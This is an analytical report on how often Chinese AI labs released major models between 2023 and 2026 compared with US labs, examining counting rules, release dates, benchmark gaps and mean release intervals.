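# How often Chinese AI labs release major models, 2023–2026

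## The labs, what they release, and who keeps count

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. They became widely known in November 2022, when the US company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A month earlier, the US government had restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training such models, and Chinese companies rushed to catch up despite the restrictions. Many began by building on Llama, a model that the US company Meta had made free to download, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

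By 2026 Chinese developers were releasing strong models so often that it was hard to keep up. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi each released one in a single week of April that year, and the three ranked highest among models that anyone can download, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The number of releases and the time between them depend on what counts as a new model and which day counts as its release. Here, a model's release date is the first day people outside the company can use it, whether through an app, a download or an API (a paid interface that lets other software use a model running on the developer's or a host's computers).

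### The developers

In its survey *State of AI* (mid-2025), Artificial Analysis sorted Chinese developers into large technology companies, start-ups and other firms with AI ambitions, such as the phone maker Xiaomi. The table lists four large companies and four start-ups. "Open weights" means that anyone can download a model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output.

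| Developer | Background | Main model family | Usual form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen | Open weights in many sizes; some of the largest "Max" models through an API only |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Doubao, Seed | Closed; through its own apps and its cloud service |
| Tencent | Games, and the messaging app WeChat | Hunyuan, later Hy | Mostly closed in 2025; open weights for Hy3 and Hy4 Preview in 2026 |
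| Baidu | Search engine | ERNIE | Closed until June 2025, then open weights for some flagships |
| DeepSeek | Start-up (2023) from the trading firm High-Flyer | V series, R series | Open weights |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up (2023) | Kimi | Open weights for K2 and K3, under its own licences |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | Start-up (2019) from Tsinghua University | GLM | Open weights, often after a spell of paid access |
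| MiniMax | Start-up (2021), publisher of the chat app Talkie | MiniMax M series | Open weights |

Company size affects what labs release. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and concentrate on a single flagship, the most capable general-purpose model a lab offers at a given time. Alibaba has a cloud business and can maintain a family of models in different sizes, as well as models for images and speech. Counting every model therefore makes Alibaba look much busier than DeepSeek, even in a month when each has released one new flagship.

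Some of the habits described in the table's last column are recent. Baidu's chief executive had been among the strongest advocates of closed models in China before the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026 but decided in July to open Qwen 3.8 Max. The programmer Simon Willison recorded both of Alibaba's decisions in his running log of Chinese releases, *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026). ByteDance is probably the hardest of the eight to follow from outside because it builds its models straight into products such as TikTok, so a new version can reach users without the company releasing a file that outsiders can inspect.

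The US labs used for comparison are OpenAI (GPT and the o series), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't release the weights of their leading models, though Google publishes those of its smaller Gemma models and OpenAI released those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Meta published the weights of its Llama models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, so totals by country can add up to more than the number of models.

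### One family, several counts

DeepSeek's V4 includes nearly every type of release. V4 is a generation, meaning a new main version. The previous generation, V3, appeared in December 2024, and DeepSeek followed it with V3-0324, V3.1, V3.2-Exp and V3.2 in 2025. Those four are updates, which are new releases within a generation, often the same base model with further training.

V4 came out in late April 2026 as two size variants, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which differ mainly in their number of parameters. A bigger model is usually more capable and costs more to run. The current Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and the current Flash has 304 billion, so Pro is the flagship.

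DeepSeek presented both April models as previews. A preview is a version that outsiders can use while the developer is still working on it, and it counts as a release under the definition above. Others may date a release from the finished version, which can move the date by months. Tencent launched a preview of Hy3 in late April 2026, gathered feedback from more than 50 products, trained the model further and published the final version on 6 July. Alibaba used the word more loosely in August, when it described Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model people could download and run, as an early preview of the architecture of its next generation, Qwen4.

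The V4 updates, Flash 0731 and Pro 0813, came out at the end of July and in mid-August and are named for their release dates. By then V4 could correctly be counted as one generation, three release dates or four models.

Counting only new generations would miss some significant updates. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, its reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), kept the same architecture, but Artificial Analysis scored it at 68 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, compared with 60 for the January original. The step from V2.5 to V3, a full generation, had added 11 points on the same index.

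Developers that release open weights seldom share the training data or code, and the licence may limit what a user can do. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence a month later. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its database fields, splits open weights into unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial. It has separate labels for models available through an API, those available only in a hosted product, and those never released.

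### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI selects. To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation and must have learned from data. To earn the label "notable" it must then meet at least one further test. These are the current ones, from Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
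- use by more than a million people a month;
- state-of-the-art results, as a rule on a recognised benchmark (a standard set of test tasks);
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the above, in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

A model is state of the art if there is good reason to think it was the best in existence at some task of genuine interest. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

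Citations take time to build up, so a Chinese flagship a few months old will mostly have to qualify by cost, users or performance. The cost threshold rises with the most expensive model in the world and favors models that cost more to train, whereas several Chinese labs have made a point of training cheaply. Epoch's staff can correct for this by adding models at their discretion, such as one that offers the best performance for its price on an important task, but outsiders can't reproduce those choices as easily as they can apply a threshold.

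Epoch AI has also changed its rules. Its *Database Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation, set the citation threshold at 1,000, and Epoch AI still gives that figure on the database's short FAQ page. Before comparing a count published in 2024 with one from 2026, it is worth checking which rule each used.

For each model Epoch tries to record a date, the developer's country, the form of access and the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Coverage is uneven. Of 3,731 models, Epoch AI has a date for nearly all and a country for 98%, but training compute for only 38% and a cost estimate for 6%. The choice of list makes a large difference to any total:

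| Epoch AI's list | Models |
|---|---|
| All models | 3,731 |
| Notable models | 1,128 |
| Possibly more than 10²³ operations in training | 521 |
| "Frontier" (among the largest by training compute at release) | 138 |

When a model family has several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable themselves. This keeps Alibaba's many sizes from dominating the database but leaves out some smaller models and updates. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the latest quarter will always show fewer releases than it had. The delay may affect lesser-known Chinese labs more, since Epoch finds new models partly through news coverage.

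### Artificial Analysis and Hugging Face

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on models and plots the scores against release dates, so readers can see whether a new release was better than the one before. The method works best for models the company can access. In its 2025 survey, it estimated the scores for ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and for Moonshot's Kimi K1.5, from the developers' own claims and comparable results. It gave Huawei's Pangu 5.0 no score because Huawei had published no benchmark results and offered no international API.

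The charts are also unreliable for counting releases. The survey's timeline for DeepSeek leaves out models built for a single task, and some of the charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* show only the highest-scoring variant of each model. The tests behind the scores change too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with a score of 63. Willison reported that by late October the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The newer model is unlikely to be weaker, despite its lower score. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model scores, stores the date of every data pull because a difference between two versions of the index can come from the tests as much as from the models.

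Hugging Face is a website where developers upload models for others to download. Each upload is stored in a repository, a dated folder with its own page. The site is the most complete record of open-weight releases, but it is nearly useless for tracking closed models such as Qwen 3.7 Max, which was released in May 2026 without an upload to the site.

Counting repositories would greatly overstate how often labs release major models. Tencent uploaded Hy3 as a 598-gigabyte file and as a compressed version about half that size. Unsloth, which shrinks other companies' models to run on smaller machines, published a set of compressed copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also uploaded several smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output. Only a few of these uploads count as major releases in this report.

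Derivatives are models that somebody has adapted from an existing one. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model. The figure is good evidence that people use Chinese models, but weak evidence of how often Chinese labs release them, because anyone can upload a derivative. Derivatives can also make it harder to assign a model to one country. In March 2026, Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2, from the US coding company Cursor, builds on Kimi K2.5. A count by developer's country would credit Composer 2 to the United States.

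### Which day is the release day

A developer may announce a model, open it to paying users, publish the weights and post a technical paper on four different days. Epoch AI's main database has a single "publication date" field for all of these, which Epoch defines as the date of publication, announcement or release. Where only the month is known, staff enter the 15th. These dates are accurate enough for yearly totals, but they can distort a gap of a few weeks between releases.

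A second table from Epoch AI, which lists models through December 2025 with their scores on its capability scale, has separate columns for a version's release date and the publication date. DeepSeek released DeepSeek LLM 67B, its first large general-purpose model, on 29 November 2023 and published the paper 37 days later, on 5 January 2024, so the model counts toward 2023 by release date and 2024 by publication date. The publication date can also come first, as with o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. OpenAI opened the version in the table to users 117 days later, on 16 April 2025.

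Recording a single date per model causes the most problems for updates. In the same table, Epoch lists DeepSeek's V3-0324 under the original V3, with the original's publication date of December 2024, so a count by model misses the update. But Epoch gives the May 2025 update of R1 its own entry. One row also mistakenly dates the September 2025 update of Kimi K2 to September 2024, ten months before Kimi K2 was released.

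The release date of an open-weight model is most often ambiguous because some users get access before the weights can be downloaded. Willison reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June. Epoch AI dates the model to 16 June, but the definition of release as first outside use gives 13 June.

Some releases are hard to date because the lab barely announces them. Willison found DeepSeek's Pro 0813 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many labs' models, but could find no obvious page about it from DeepSeek. The benchmark results had apparently appeared in the company's WeChat group, and users copied them to Reddit and then to the forum Hacker News. His entry is dated 12 August, a day before the date in the model's name, because it was already the 13th in China.

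## How many models each country has released

US developers released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). South Korea came third with five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. These counts come from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

Fudan University reports 61 US and 15 Chinese models in 2023, and 40 US and 15 Chinese models in 2024. The table shows each year's figures as first published.

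| Year | United States | China | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 25% |
| 2024 | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

### Revisions to earlier years

China almost certainly did not double its output in 2025, although the table appears to show that it did and The Next Web (2026) reported it that way. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, and Stanford HAI warns that its counts for past years may not match those in the previous edition. Stanford HAI's 2025 figures come from a snapshot of the database on 12 February 2026, which shows fewer new models in 2025 than in 2024 for every major region. China's count for 2024 must therefore have grown from 15 to at least 31, and the US count from 40 to at least 51.

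The same snapshot lists 98 models worldwide for 2024. If at least 51 were from the United States and at least 31 from China, then China had at most 47 and the United States at most 67. Leaving aside models with authors in both countries, which count once for each, China's output in 2024 was between 46% and 92% of the US figure, so the 60% for 2025 could be a rise or a fall.

The 2025 figures will probably grow too, since Stanford HAI took its snapshot only six weeks after the year ended. The 2024 revision is also consistent with the suspicion that Epoch AI is slower to record Chinese models, because China's count at least doubled while the US count can't have risen by much more than two-thirds. If the 2025 counts are revised in the same way, 60% is an underestimate.

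The worldwide number of models on the notable list fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census of AI models, so the decline does not mean that labs released fewer models.

A few companies account for most of both national totals. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, more than a third of China's total. DeepSeek released four; ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai released three each; and MiniMax released two. Tencent is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists. In the US, OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five and Meta three.

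Stanford HAI's country figures stop at the end of 2025. For 2026 there are only counts made by other rules.

### Other ways to count

An alternative is to count every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, regardless of whether it is cited or sets a record. Epoch AI tracks models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* gives running totals from that list up to 13 May 2026. Because the totals accumulate from 2019, comparing them with the AI Index's yearly figures requires first subtracting the previous year's total.

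The compute rule removes most of the judgement about what is notable, but Epoch AI has to estimate the compute, which is easier when a lab publishes a model's size and describes its training data. Epoch AI has an estimate it calls confident for DeepSeek V3.1 but none for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro. It lists models that plausibly passed the threshold without confirmation in a separate table, so counting only confirmed models would tend to favour labs that publish more, many of which are Chinese.

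The counts also depend on how high the threshold is. A higher threshold mostly selects for spending on compute, where US labs have the advantage. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 at around 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 40 times the current threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ would exclude all three but keep GPT-4 (released in March 2023), GPT-5 and Grok 4. It would also keep Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

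News organisations publish counts sooner but use looser criteria. Ishtiaque (2026), in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*, reports that the newspaper Nikkei Asia counted 16 Chinese models released in September 2026 alone, more than half of China's total of notable models for all of 2025. According to Ishtiaque, Nikkei Asia counted only releases from leading companies, so it selected models by developer rather than by quality. Showing that China released more models than the United States would require a count of US labs by the same rule. Nikkei Asia also found that development cycles had become much shorter in both countries.

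In August 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily reported that nine Chinese companies had released ten models since June, a figure Fong repeats in *Chinas AI boom triggers global tech realignment*. The newspaper didn't list all ten, so the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *70天超10款模型* (2026), compiled a list from its own coverage. It also counted ten models, but from eight companies, and noted that the true number was higher because it had left out models for robots.

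Only three of the ten releases are new generations of a general-purpose model: MiniMax M3, Kimi K3 and LongCat-2.0 (from the delivery company Meituan). Of the other seven, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates video, and Tencent had already made Hy3 available as a preview in April. The remaining five are new versions within an existing generation: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's two updates of V4.

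China ranks first in the least selective count. IntuitionLabs' *An Overview of Chinese Open-Source LLMs (Sept 2025)* (2025) cites Chinese state media as saying that China had released 1,509 of the world's approximately 3,755 language models by July 2025, or 40%. This count includes every model equally, whether it is a minor company's first chatbot or DeepSeek R1.

### Whether the counts track capability

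China's share of notable models may have been rising, but US developers made every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

In the second half of 2025, Chinese labs released many models but made little progress on the index. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145.3 in July. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, released between September and December, all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Over roughly the same months, US labs went from 147.4 with Grok 4 to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro. Most of these scores have a margin of error of around three points, so the differences among the Chinese models are not meaningful, but the gap of almost nine points to Gemini 3 Pro probably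 is.

How many months a gap in points represents depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, close to the score of Alibaba's July model. Alibaba released its model 100 days after o3 became available to users but 217 days after OpenAI announced o3, so the lag could be put at about three months or about seven.

Artificial Analysis used its own index to put the lag at under three months in its mid-2025 survey. That figure covers a single moment, shortly after DeepSeek updated R1, while Epoch AI's is a three-year average that includes the much larger gaps of the early period. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* describes a similar pattern, in which the gap narrowed around R1's launch in early 2025 and then widened again as US companies moved ahead.

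Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap reasonably describes 2023 to 2025, but its data are too old to show the gap after the 2026 releases. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, was still quoting the estimate in August 2026.

The countries look much closer when measured by user preference. Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, uses the votes to give models scores similar to chess ratings. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek R1 came within five points of the best US model in February 2025. By March 2026, the US lead was 39 points (1,503 to 1,464), which Stanford HAI gives as 2.7%.

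That percentage is easy to misread because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. The difference in points is more meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. The lead is real but modest, and Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although the Arena gap had been 0.4% in February 2025.

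If the number of notable models were a good guide to capability, the developers at the top of this table should also have the highest Arena scores.

| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | Best Arena score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 1,481 |
| Google | 12 | 1,494 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 1,449 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 1,503 |
| xAI | 5 | 1,495 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 1,424 |
| ByteDance | 3 | 1,464 |
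| Meta | 3 | 1,335 |

Labs that released more notable models did not always score higher. Anthropic scored highest with seven, ahead of OpenAI with 19. ByteDance had the best Chinese model after three notable releases in 2025, while Alibaba, which has a much wider range of models, had 11 and scored lower.

### The new tests of October 2026

In August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. IT之家 notes that it cost about one thirty-ninth as much per task as Claude Opus 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored higher than DeepSeek's model and ranked fourth in the world. Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests at the end of October.

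The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?") that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still the best Chinese model on version 5.0.2 of the index, but ranks 12th with a score of 47. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon both have 62.

Artificial Analysis had added real software engineering work, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more test questions that are not public. Harder tests can reveal larger gaps between models. For example, two models might score 95 and 92 on an old test but 60 and 35 on a new one, which would increase the gap from 3 points to 25 even though neither model had changed. Private questions may also affect the gap, because developers can't train their models on them.

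The ten-point gap in August and the 18-point gap in December came from different tests and different models, so they don't show that China fell eight points further behind. The new tests also weren't the only cause of the fall from fourth to 12th. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would have lost places even on the old tests.

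Another weakness of rank is that it depends on how many models each lab releases. 祁 found that almost all of the top ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The eleven models ranked ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro come from far fewer than eleven companies, and a lab that lists three strong versions of its flagship can push a rival down three places with a single advance. The score is more informative, and 47 against 65 is a large gap.

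祁 thinks the new version is better because finishing long coding and research tasks now matters more than answering questions. That is a fair argument for anyone who wants a model to do such work. It also means that the old ranking probably overstated how good Kimi K3.1 Pro was for those uses, and that the near-parity in October was partly due to the choice of tests. The older mix of tests may still be more relevant for a company that mainly needs cheap, competent answers.

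It is harder to say whether the gap is now growing. 祁 suggests the US lead may partly reflect timing, since any comparison just after several US launches will look bad for China. But he leans towards lasting causes: limits on chips, US labs' use of their own models to speed up research, and new barriers to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and 祁 accepts that nobody outside the companies can tell how much such data helped their models.

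## How long each lab waits between releases

DeepSeek released a new model every 92 days on average between January 2025 and April 2026. It also took 16 months to get from V3 to V4. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they count different releases. The calculation is the same for both:

mean release interval = (last date − first date) ÷ (number of releases − 1)

DeepSeek's 92-day mean comes from six release dates in its *Change Log* (2026): R1 on 20 January 2025, V3-0324 on 24 March, the R1 update on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August, V3.2 on 1 December, and the V4 preview on 24 April 2026. The gaps are 63, 65, 85, 102 and 144 days, for a total of 459. Dividing the total by five, the number of gaps and one less than the number of releases, gives about 92. The mean depends only on the first and last dates and the number of releases, because the dates in between cancel out.

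Those gaps grow steadily longer only because the list leaves out two DeepSeek releases from September 2025. V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September, mainly fixed problems users had reported, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English. V3.2-Exp followed a week later with a way of processing long texts that takes less compute, and DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half (DeepSeek, 2026). With both releases included, the gaps are 63, 65, 85, 32, 7, 63 and 144 days.

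| Releases counted | Period | Number | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generations only (V3 and V4) | Dec 2024 – Apr 2026 | 2 | 484 days |
| The six releases above | Jan 2025 – Apr 2026 | 6 | 92 days |
| The six, plus V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp | Jan 2025 – Apr 2026 | 8 | 66 days |
| Every date with a new model in the change log | Jan 2025 – Oct 2026 | 13 | 53 days |

The last row is the most useful for developers who use DeepSeek's API, because it shows how often the model behind the API can change. The first row is closer to how long DeepSeek needs for a new generation, though this depends on how the company names its models. For example, V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026, has a name that suggests an update, but DeepSeek describes it as the smallest member of a new architecture family.

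### The three-month claim

Artificial Analysis wrote in its mid-2025 survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba had gone no more than about three months between new models over the previous two years. For DeepSeek, this is roughly right from May 2024, when its change log begins. Its longest gap between general-purpose models from then until the survey was 96 days, from V2.5 on 5 September 2024 to an improved V2.5 on 10 December.

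The survey's claim about the time between releases is wrong for the first part of the period. DeepSeek released its 67B model in November 2023 and V2 in May 2024, more than five months later. The survey's timeline of DeepSeek models also has a seven-month gap between V2 and the December version of V2.5, because it omits the smaller updates in between. For Alibaba, the survey's chart of leading open models shows no Alibaba model between QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024 and Qwen3, which Epoch AI dates to 29 April 2025. The claim may still hold for Alibaba if all of its many other models count, but it doesn't hold for its strongest ones.

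DeepSeek has since broken the pattern, even under a broad definition of a release. It added no new model to its API in the 144 days between V3.2 and the V4 preview.

### Other labs under one rule

For every lab, the table below counts the first general-purpose model with each new version number, whatever its size. Tencent's preview of Hy3 and the finished Hy3 therefore count as one release, and models built only for images or coding don't count. The table gives ranges where only the month of a launch is known.

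| Lab | New versions in 2026 | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), 5.6 (by 31 Jul), 6 (3 Sep), 6.1 (by 23 Oct), 6.2 (Nov) | 48–55 days |
| Anthropic (Opus only) | Opus 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 59 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (17 Feb), 3.6 (by 22 Apr), 3.7 (May), 3.8 (by 20 Jul), 4 (Nov) | 64–72 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (12 Feb), 5.1 (7 Apr), 5.2 (13 Jun), 5.3 (14 Aug), 5.4 (23 Nov) | 71 days |
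| MiniMax | M2.5 (12 Feb), M2.7 (18 Mar), M3 (1 Jun), M3.1 (19 Oct) | 83 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 (Feb), 3.5 (by June), 3.6 (by 31 Jul), 4 (by 23 Oct) | at most 88 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (Apr), K3 (Jul), K3.1 (23 Oct) | 90 days |
| Tencent | Hy3 (late Apr), Hy4 (29 Aug) | about 125 days (one gap) |
| DeepSeek | V4 (24 Apr), V4.1 (10 Sep) | 139 days (one gap) |
| ByteDance | Seed2.0 (by Feb) | no second date |

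OpenAI and Anthropic had the shortest intervals, but those of Alibaba and Z.ai were not much longer. Anthropic's figure of 59 days covers only its Opus models. The company also sells a separate Fable line, so it releases strong models more often than that.

The US labs have sped up more than the Chinese labs. By Epoch AI's dates, Anthropic averaged 93 days between Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 in 2025, and OpenAI averaged 63 days between GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2. Google took 238 days to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Z.ai averaged 74 days between GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, almost the same as in 2026. Each lab has so few releases that a single late launch can move its average by weeks, but the change at Google is too large to explain that way.

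The best dates come from the labs' own logs. Z.ai's *New Released* (2026) dates GLM-4.5 to 28 July 2025, eight days before Epoch AI's publication date. The logs can lag behind a launch, though. Z.ai dates GLM-5.3 to 18 August 2026, but SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* dates the announcement to 14 August, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) had reported the launch by 17 August. The choice of date doesn't change the mean in the table, because GLM-5.3 is in the middle of the series.

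MiniMax's *Models* (2026) gives the date of M3.1. The dates of M2.5 and M2.7 come from SemiAnalysis, and the date of M3 comes from systems-analysis.ru. Most of the dates for Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent are the days Willison wrote about the models, so these dates may be a day or so late. The source for the November launches of Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Astra is *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

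A mean interval also leaves out any wait that is still going on. MiniMax averaged 55 days between flagship releases from M2.5 to M3, then went at least 162 days without another, up to the latest entry in its notes on 10 November. These figures exclude M3.1, a "Flash" model that MiniMax presents as an efficient option for everyday work.

### Pooled intervals

Many of the most striking figures combine several labs, so the interval between releases can shrink without any lab getting faster. If n labs each release a model every T days, the group releases one every T/n days on average. Ten labs that each take 100 days would together release a model every ten days, and adding ten more such labs would cut that to five.

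This matters for the comparison in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) ("A new flagship every six days on average"), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article counts flagships over the 265 days from 1 January to 22 September 2026.

| Group | Flagships | Pooled interval | Average per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 | 19 days | 38 days |
| Ten Chinese labs | at least 28 | 9 days | at most 95 days |
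| All twelve | at least 42 | 6 days | at most 76 days |

The Chinese labs together released flagships twice as often as the two US labs, but individually they waited about two and a half times as long between releases. The comparison of individual labs is slightly unfair to China because it sets a broad group of ten against two of the busiest US labs. OpenAI released six flagships in the period, or one every 44 days, and Anthropic released eight, or one every 33 days.

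ARK Invest, a US asset manager, put the median gap between releases at 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026, counting five US labs together. Multiplying by five gives a wait per lab of about 188 days in 2023 and 55 days in early 2026.

The multiplication is only approximate because the formula applies to means, and ARK's figures are medians. When releases come in bunches, most gaps are short and a few are long, so the median is lower than the mean. If release dates were random, the median would be about 69% of the mean, and an 11-day median would correspond to 79 days per lab. The same correction would raise the 2023 figure to about 270 days. With or without the correction, the interval fell by about 70%.

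Nikkei's September 2026 finding is easy to confuse with these figures. According to a Chinese summary, 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), the newspaper measured how often each of nine companies updated its high-performance models. Five were American, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and Moonshot. The average interval since April was 44 days, a third of what it had been, which implies an earlier average of about 132 days.

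Nikkei's 44 days is thus an average per company, comparable to ARK's 55 days, not its 11. If nine companies each released a model every 44 days, a new model would appear about every five days. The average for Chinese labs alone could differ from 44 days, because the overall average would be the same if the US companies averaged 35 days and the Chinese ones 55. Most of the intervals in the table of versions above are longer than 44 days, so Nikkei probably counted some models that a rule based on version numbers leaves out.

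Nikkei Asia's count of 16 Chinese models in September must be broader. If each company released one model every 44 days, it would take about 23 companies to release 16 in a month.

### Whether short intervals mean small updates

A lab can shorten its intervals by splitting the same progress into more releases. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), by the monitoring service SwiftAlerts, tries to avoid this by leaving out minor versions. It counts six major releases from Anthropic in the year to June 2026, five from OpenAI, four from Google and two from DeepSeek. It describes DeepSeek's pace as quarterly, but two releases a year is one every six months. The count may also favour the US labs, because it includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as major releases although they are numbered like minor versions.

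Raschka writes in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that DeepSeek released no major model for 10 or 11 months after R1, only smaller ones such as V3.1 and V3.2-Exp. He thought a year between major models was reasonable given the work involved, though some people on social media had already declared the team finished.

Short intervals between DeepSeek's releases do not appear to have meant small updates. Its scores from Artificial Analysis rose from 20 for the 67B model to 68 for the May 2025 update of R1.

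| Step | Wait | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 67B to V2 | more than 5 months | 3 |
| V2 to V2.5 (December version) | 7 months | 12 |
| V2.5 (December version) to V3 | 16 days | 11 |
| V3 to R1 | 25 days | 14 |
| R1 to its May 2025 update | 128 days | 8 |

The releases that followed the two shortest waits gained 11 and 14 points, while the one that followed a wait of more than five months gained only three. Labs work on several models at once, so the time between two releases is a poor guide to how long either took to develop. DeepSeek released V3 16 days after its previous release, but had clearly been working on it for longer.

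The objection is stronger for the rest of 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 scored 139.3, V3-0324 136.5, the R1 update 141.8, V3.1 138.5 and V3.2 144.6. DeepSeek's best score rose by about five points in more than ten months, and two of the four releases after R1 didn't raise it, though they had other uses. V3.1, for instance, combined quick answers and longer reasoning in a single model and reasoned faster than the R1 update. Treating every release as a step forward in capability would therefore overstate DeepSeek's progress.

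Some updates in 2026 were substantial. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, and the version released 37 days later scored 42.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score without tools rose from 36.8 to 42.6. DeepSeek also reported that the July update of V4-Flash, which had the same architecture and size as the April preview, far outperformed the preview of the much larger V4-Pro.

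DeepSeek achieved the July gains by redoing only post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. TechNode reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored 50% higher on Z.ai's internal coding test. Skipping the long first stage of training is probably one reason labs can release updates every month or two, while a new generation takes much longer.

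### Why releases bunch together

Chinese labs hurried to release models before Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, Z.ai and MiniMax followed with GLM-5 and M2.5 on 12 February, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 by the holiday. 新智元 counted new flagships from four labs in the week before the holiday, and again from four labs between 20 and 24 April.

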